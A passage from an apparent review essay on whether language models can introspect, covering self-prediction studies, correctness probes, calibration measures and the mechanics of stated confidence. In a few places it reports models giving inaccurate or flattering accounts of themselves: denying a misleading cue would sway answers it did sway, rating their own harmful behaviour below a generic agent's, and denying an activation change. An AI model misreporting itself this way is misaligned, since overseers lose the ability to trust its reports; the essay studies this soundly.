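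Binder and colleagues did not examine their models' internals, so the mechanism remained speculative in their work. The best evidence for a similar mechanism is the patching experiment in *Introspective Coupling*, although the models there were explaining the effect of a cue, not predicting a letter.

### Privileged access without knowledge of the pathway

Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that one can't derive from training data. A model passes their test if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a second, stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report. In their experiments, the second model had only examples of the first model's behaviour, which they treat as roughly equivalent to its training data. Self-prediction counts as introspection by this standard.

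The answer is less clear under Song and colleagues' definition. Llama beats the other model here, but their definition compares Llama with any outsider who uses no more computation. Someone with access to Llama can give it the original prompt and look at the second letter of the reply, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. This method is almost always right, whereas Llama's own prediction is wrong about half the time.

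Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation satisfies the privileged access condition, but say it fails their second-order condition because the model runs its ordinary computation and uses the result without representing that computation as its own. Jack Lindsey takes a similar view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He thinks language models have a better model of themselves than others can have, because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that this doesn't show they are explicitly aware of how they process text.

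Self-simulation gives a model the result of a computation but no description of the steps. If asked for the last digit of the answer it would give to 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku could run its two addition paths, arrive at 95 and correctly answer 5. Its explanation could still describe carrying the 1, because the simulation provides no information about which features were active.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that simulates its answer routes the question's tokens through experts, but the simulation produces only the answer, not the numbers of the experts used. The question is also about a run that has not happened yet, so there is no past route to report.

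### Judgements about sentences

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tests self-knowledge without any fine-tuning. Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answers as evidence of those people's internal grammar. The researchers examined whether a language model's answers reveal its internal grammar in the same way.

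For a model, they could measure that internal preference directly. Given two nearly identical sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the model's preference is

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They then asked the model in words which sentence was better, and calculated a second preference M from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders. If model A has special access to its own probabilities, its M should track its own D more closely than it tracks the D of any other model B.

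To control for similarity between models, the researchers compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo that differ only in the random seed. They measured how similar each pair was and looked for an extra advantage when A and B were the same model.

The experiments gave no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers tracked the probabilities of its close relatives about as well as its own. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, only when the answers and probabilities came from largely unrelated models. Once similarity between models was taken into account, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

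In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text, using encyclopedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right answer that all models could share, so an individual model's preferences should have been easier to see there. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

The researchers point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity in this way. A version of Binder's test with two seed variants of one model would control for it. If models predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves, a close relative should predict a model nearly as well as the model predicts itself, because the relative could simulate its own answer and the two answers would usually match.

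The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder's models could hardly predict themselves either until they were trained to do so, and Song, Hu and Mahowald did not train theirs. They also asked their models about English, not about the models' own probabilities. A model may give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability because its words are more common, and still correctly say that the grammatical one is better. The study shows that such judgements are a poor guide to a model's internal preferences, but it is less conclusive about whether a model could report those preferences if asked for them.

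### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., March 2026) reported a self-advantage in models without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. The scores below are the lowest and highest among ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kth word | Predict a particular word of the answer it would give | 38% to 60% |
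| Ethical dilemma | Predict how it would choose after reasoning in writing | 54% to 70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of several similar questions led to its response | 36% to 61% |
| Heads-Up | Guess a secret word from clues that another copy wrote | 91% to 99% |

The researchers also had the models predict one another. They report that a model generally predicts itself better than its peers predict it (p = 0.021), but they show the margin only in a chart. The peer score is an average over all other models according to the text, but an average of the best ones according to the chart's caption.

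The main results table lists the ten models, which average 63.4%, and an unexplained row labelled "Self Introspection", which averages 64.2%. If that row gives the models' scores at predicting themselves and the other rows give their scores at predicting their peers, the overall margin in favour of self-prediction would be less than one point. It would be about six points for dilemmas and two for the kth word, but negative for the other two tasks.

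The margin is harder to interpret than Binder's because the peers had no examples of the target's behaviour. A model may predict its own opening word better than its peers do only because it already has the relevant habits, while its peers have to infer them. The study also doesn't control for similarity. In Heads-Up, two copies of a model share the same associations, so clues from one will suit the other even without self-knowledge.

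### Attention diffusion

The proposed mechanism comes from the dilemma task. Naphade and colleagues compared three probability distributions over the two options: the model's choice after written reasoning (p), its prediction of that choice, and its immediate "gut" answer. They measured how far each of the last two was from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model picks option A with probability 0.9 after reasoning, a gut answer of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37 and a prediction of 0.8 has one of 0.04. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned choice than the gut answers were.

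To find out why, they examined Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. They applied the model's output matrix to earlier layers and found that, in a sample dilemma, the gut answer and the prediction diverged at layer 60. In that layer, the last token spread its attention over more of the text when the model was predicting, which they call "attention diffusion". The last token's attention weight on itself was 0.059 for the gut answer and 0.008 for the prediction. Giving the gut run the prediction run's attention pattern produced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs. Across all the dilemmas, attention in layer 60 was consistently more spread out in prediction runs.

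The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may not be using any information about itself. The prediction prompt mentions a detailed, step-by-step process, which could be enough to make the model consider more of the story. It is also longer than the gut prompt, so the last token has more text to spread its attention over. A useful control would be to ask the same model how a different model, or a careful person, would decide after long thought. If attention spread just as much, the effect would not be specific to self-prediction.

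In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model also learned to give the right word when asked what its first word would be, although the training did not include that question. They see this as a sign that self-prediction can arise from ordinary training. However, they allowed only the 50 assigned words as replies on that question, so a model that had merely linked each question with its word would do well, whatever else the prompt asked.

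### Predicting a tendency

Later studies have tested newer models on more varied questions. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the statement would affect their answer, both models said no. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small task would call certain standard functions, because most programmers would use one, but only one of five samples did.

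Opus was relying on what is usual in general, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026) find in *Strangers to Themselves* that models mostly do the same when they describe their behaviour. They measured how often models show some behaviour under different conditions, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects. They used nine evaluations and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Then they compared ways of predicting which conditions would produce the behaviour most often.

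| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
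| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as asking it about itself. In some of the evaluations, most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. The main effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering, with models estimating their own rate of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies, although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

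Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training with four models. It worked for the kind of question used in training, but it didn't transfer broadly, and it changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. After one round, a model could be describing how it used to behave. This result is compatible with Binder's finding that predictions follow a change in behaviour, because the two concern different kinds of facts. A model can work out its answer to a single prompt in one pass, but it can't simulate how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations, because no single pass computes that. Blandfort and Pawar think that training can then only teach the model a stored fact about itself, which goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

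## Predicting whether one's own answer is right

A model that is asked "Are you sure?" is predicting whether its own answer is right. Researchers can grade this prediction against an answer key, and models often do well. But other models usually predict a model's mistakes about as well as the model itself does, so a good score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In factual recall, models do seem to have a little information about their own correctness that other models lack, but researchers found it by training classifiers on the models' activations, not by asking the models.

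### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| A | 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
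| B | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| C | 99% | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| C | 90% | 40 | 0 | 0% |

A and B are perfectly calibrated, but B's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is always the same. C is badly calibrated because it is 90% confident in answers that are all wrong. But C has perfect discrimination, meaning that its confidence levels completely separate its right answers from its wrong ones, for anyone who knows which levels go with which.

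The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − r_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N answers, c_b is the average confidence in that group and r_b the share that is right. It is 0 for A and B and 0.37 for C. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.71, B scores 0.5 and C scores 1.0.

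A predictor can do well on both measures without any access to the model's internals, because people can judge how hard a question is by reading it. Most people would guess that a model knows the capital of France and may not know which state opened a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. Someone with a record of the model's past answers could turn such guesses into calibrated percentages.

### Models that mostly know what they know

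*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an influential study of whether language models can judge their own knowledge. It tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On questions with lettered answer options, the probabilities that the largest model gave to options closely matched how often options with those probabilities were correct. The models also answered open questions and then judged whether their answers were true. Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50% likely to be true were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

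This second task is about the world rather than the model. To get closer to self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". For the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted the correct answers. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. For the question about the rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came before the question.

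Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training texts, on questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Model | Mean P(IK) where only A was right (650 questions) | Mean P(IK) where only B was right (826 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
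| B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions it got right itself, but only by about six percentage points. The questions' general difficulty can't explain this difference. In a second test, both models were trained to predict the same model's results. Model B learned to predict B's results better than model A did (an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85), but A was no better than B at predicting A's.

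The title *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* poorly describes the confidence that users see today. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had no chat training, and they took confidence from token probabilities. They noticed that training on human feedback seemed to worsen calibration, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it. Chatbot users usually see a number that the model writes out, and in small models this number is often much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on a hard multiple-choice exam. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

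It is hard to say in general whether stated confidence or token probability better predicts whether an answer is right, because the result can depend on the prompt used to measure the probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and measured their token probabilities, changing only the text that came before them. The average AUROC of those probabilities was 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

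### Models that predict each other's mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by another model on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether an answer to an exam question was right. Each model learned to do this for its own answers and the other model's, once seeing only the question and once seeing the answer too.

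| Model being predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts both models' correctness better than Llama does, and its lead is largest when it judges Llama's visible answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam questions right and Llama 78.3%. A model that knows the correct answer can easily spot a wrong one. With exam scores this high, a predictor that always answered "right" would roughly match the question-only accuracies, so the AUROCs are more informative.

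The researchers then trained a single Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models and compared it with eight copies, each trained on one model's record. The general predictor was right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for the specialised ones, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It beat the copy trained on Qwen3-8B's own record by 83.4% to 81.4%. It also beat a specialist at predicting Phi-3-mini, although the general predictor had not been trained on that model's record. The comparison favours the general predictor somewhat, because it was trained on about eight times as many examples as any one specialist.

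The predictor's skill transferred less well to new kinds of question. When it was trained only on exam questions, its AUROC on trivia matched that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data nearly closed this gap. It had evidently learned a lot about which questions and answers tend to go wrong for language models in general.

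### Questions on which models disagree

If two models get the same questions right and wrong, a signal in one model that predicts its own correctness also predicts the other's. Both models could then have a private signal without either predicting its own correctness better than the other model does. *Masked by Consensus* tests this possibility with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

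The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe reads the target's own activations at the end of the question, before the target writes an answer. An external probe reads another model's activations on the same question but is still trained on whether the target answered correctly. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on all the questions, then scored them separately on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

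| Type of task | All questions | Only questions on which the models disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall (three datasets) | External probes match the self-probe for two of the three models | The self-probe wins in all nine combinations of model and dataset |
| Mathematics (two datasets) | External probes match the self-probe | The self-probe has no advantage |

The factual advantage closes about 5% of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score. For example, if the external probe's AUROC is 0.50, the self-probe's is about 0.525. The advantage is absent in early layers, appears between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. This would fit the model gradually retrieving a fact that it may or may not have stored. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, by contrast, depends more on its structure, which any model can read.

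Even in factual recall, most of the information that predicts whether a model will answer correctly is in the question's text. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes still achieved between 54% and 75% of their usual performance above chance. Questions about famous subjects are easier, and a reader can tell from the text whether a subject is famous.

Testing only on disagreements may also exaggerate how much information a model has about its own correctness beyond what an outsider can get. An external probe may have learned to rely on signs that the external model will answer correctly. Those signs help when the two models agree, but they always point to the wrong prediction when the models disagree. The researchers avoided training on disagreements for a similar reason, but the effect remains in the test. The gap is still evidence of a private signal, because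 the external probe can only be wrong in this way if the external model's activations contain a private signal about that model's own correctness.

The signal is also weak in absolute terms. In a follow-up that added Qwen-3-32B, the published differences imply that the self-probes' AUROCs, averaged over layers, were roughly 0.49 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on all factual questions. Even a model that reported this signal perfectly would be close to guessing on the disagreements, where private knowledge matters most.

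A probe trained to predict correctness may also track the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their own answers were right, then looked at cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu took the direction in the activations that separates right from wrong answers to mathematics problems and applied it to questions about films, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the direction ranked the wrong answers that the model endorsed above the right ones that it rejected, so it followed the model's opinion more than the truth. Lu used activations from after the answer, while *Masked by Consensus* used activations from before it, so the finding may not carry over, but it is a reason to interpret such probes with caution.

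### Do the two studies conflict?

Neither study finds that a model reliably predicts its own correctness better than a good outside predictor across a complete set of questions. *Masked by Consensus* finds an advantage only on factual questions where models disagree, which Xiao and colleagues did not score separately.

Xiao and colleagues' question-only results also show a slight hint of the same advantage. They report AUROCs for three pairs of models. Within each pair, I compared the models' average AUROC for predicting themselves with their average for predicting each other, which cancels out the effect of one model being the better predictor. Self-prediction is ahead in all three pairs, by 0.005 to 0.013. Differences this small could be chance, but they are about what one would expect if a weak private signal mattered on only a fifth of the questions.

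When the answer is shown, the same calculation favours other models, by 0.014 and 0.017 in the two pairs with published figures. A likely reason is that whatever leads a model to a wrong answer also tends to make that answer look right to it. Kim and Kang likewise found that a model's stated confidence is biased towards its own wrong answers. In a test without any fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues had five models judge one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it judged its own least well. A user who wants an answer checked is therefore better off asking a second, stronger model than asking the first one whether it is sure.

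Xiao and colleagues tested predictions made by a fine-tuned language model itself, whereas *Masked by Consensus* used a separate classifier, so its models never reported anything. Its positive result shows that the activations contain some information about correctness, which is a precondition for reporting it.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when a user requests it or has already stored it. They studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence was reasonably good on trivia (an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71).

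The researchers could change Gemma's stated confidence by replacing its activations at the line break just after the answer, which the model processes before any request for a confidence rating. Activations from a question on which Gemma had been confident raised its stated confidence in an unrelated answer, and activations from a question on which it had been unsure lowered it. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

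They also blocked attention between particular tokens. Preventing the last token before the rating from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition, while preventing it from attending to the line break changed up to 21%. So Gemma seems to form an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later, although other routes must also contribute. This makes stated confidence a rare example of a report that draws on a stored internal state without special training.

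The stored state contains more than the probability of the answer's words. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, but they leave open whether this is introspection in a stronger sense.

A later paper by the first author alone, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that the state represents the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Four models answered questions, rated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale, and then decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated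 token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, typically by 0.13. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

### What confidence leaves out

Even an accurate confidence rating contains almost no information about the pathway behind the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the answer's first word. This had no noticeable effect on Gemma's later confidence rating. The rating is based on the finished answer and depends little on the step that started it.

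The components that produce the rating also differ from those that find the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which two 3-billion-parameter models were confidently wrong. They replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and traced which components accounted for the change in confidence. In both models, a small group in the middle and late layers accounted for most of it, and the group was largely the same across three sets of questions. The circuit for recalling facts starts in earlier layers. By adjusting ten components in the Qwen model while it gave its rating, Zhao and colleagues cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on one set from 0.49 to 0.11. The answers had already been written, so the adjustment changed the stated confidence without changing the pathway that produced the answers.

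Confidence can still indicate that something in the computation has changed. Ferrara's Qwen model gave lower ratings after he altered its activations, even though it denied any alteration. But an obscure question or a misleading prompt could just as easily lower the rating, and the rating doesn't identify a layer, a head or an expert. An MoE model could use different experts on two runs of the same question and report 80% confidence both times.
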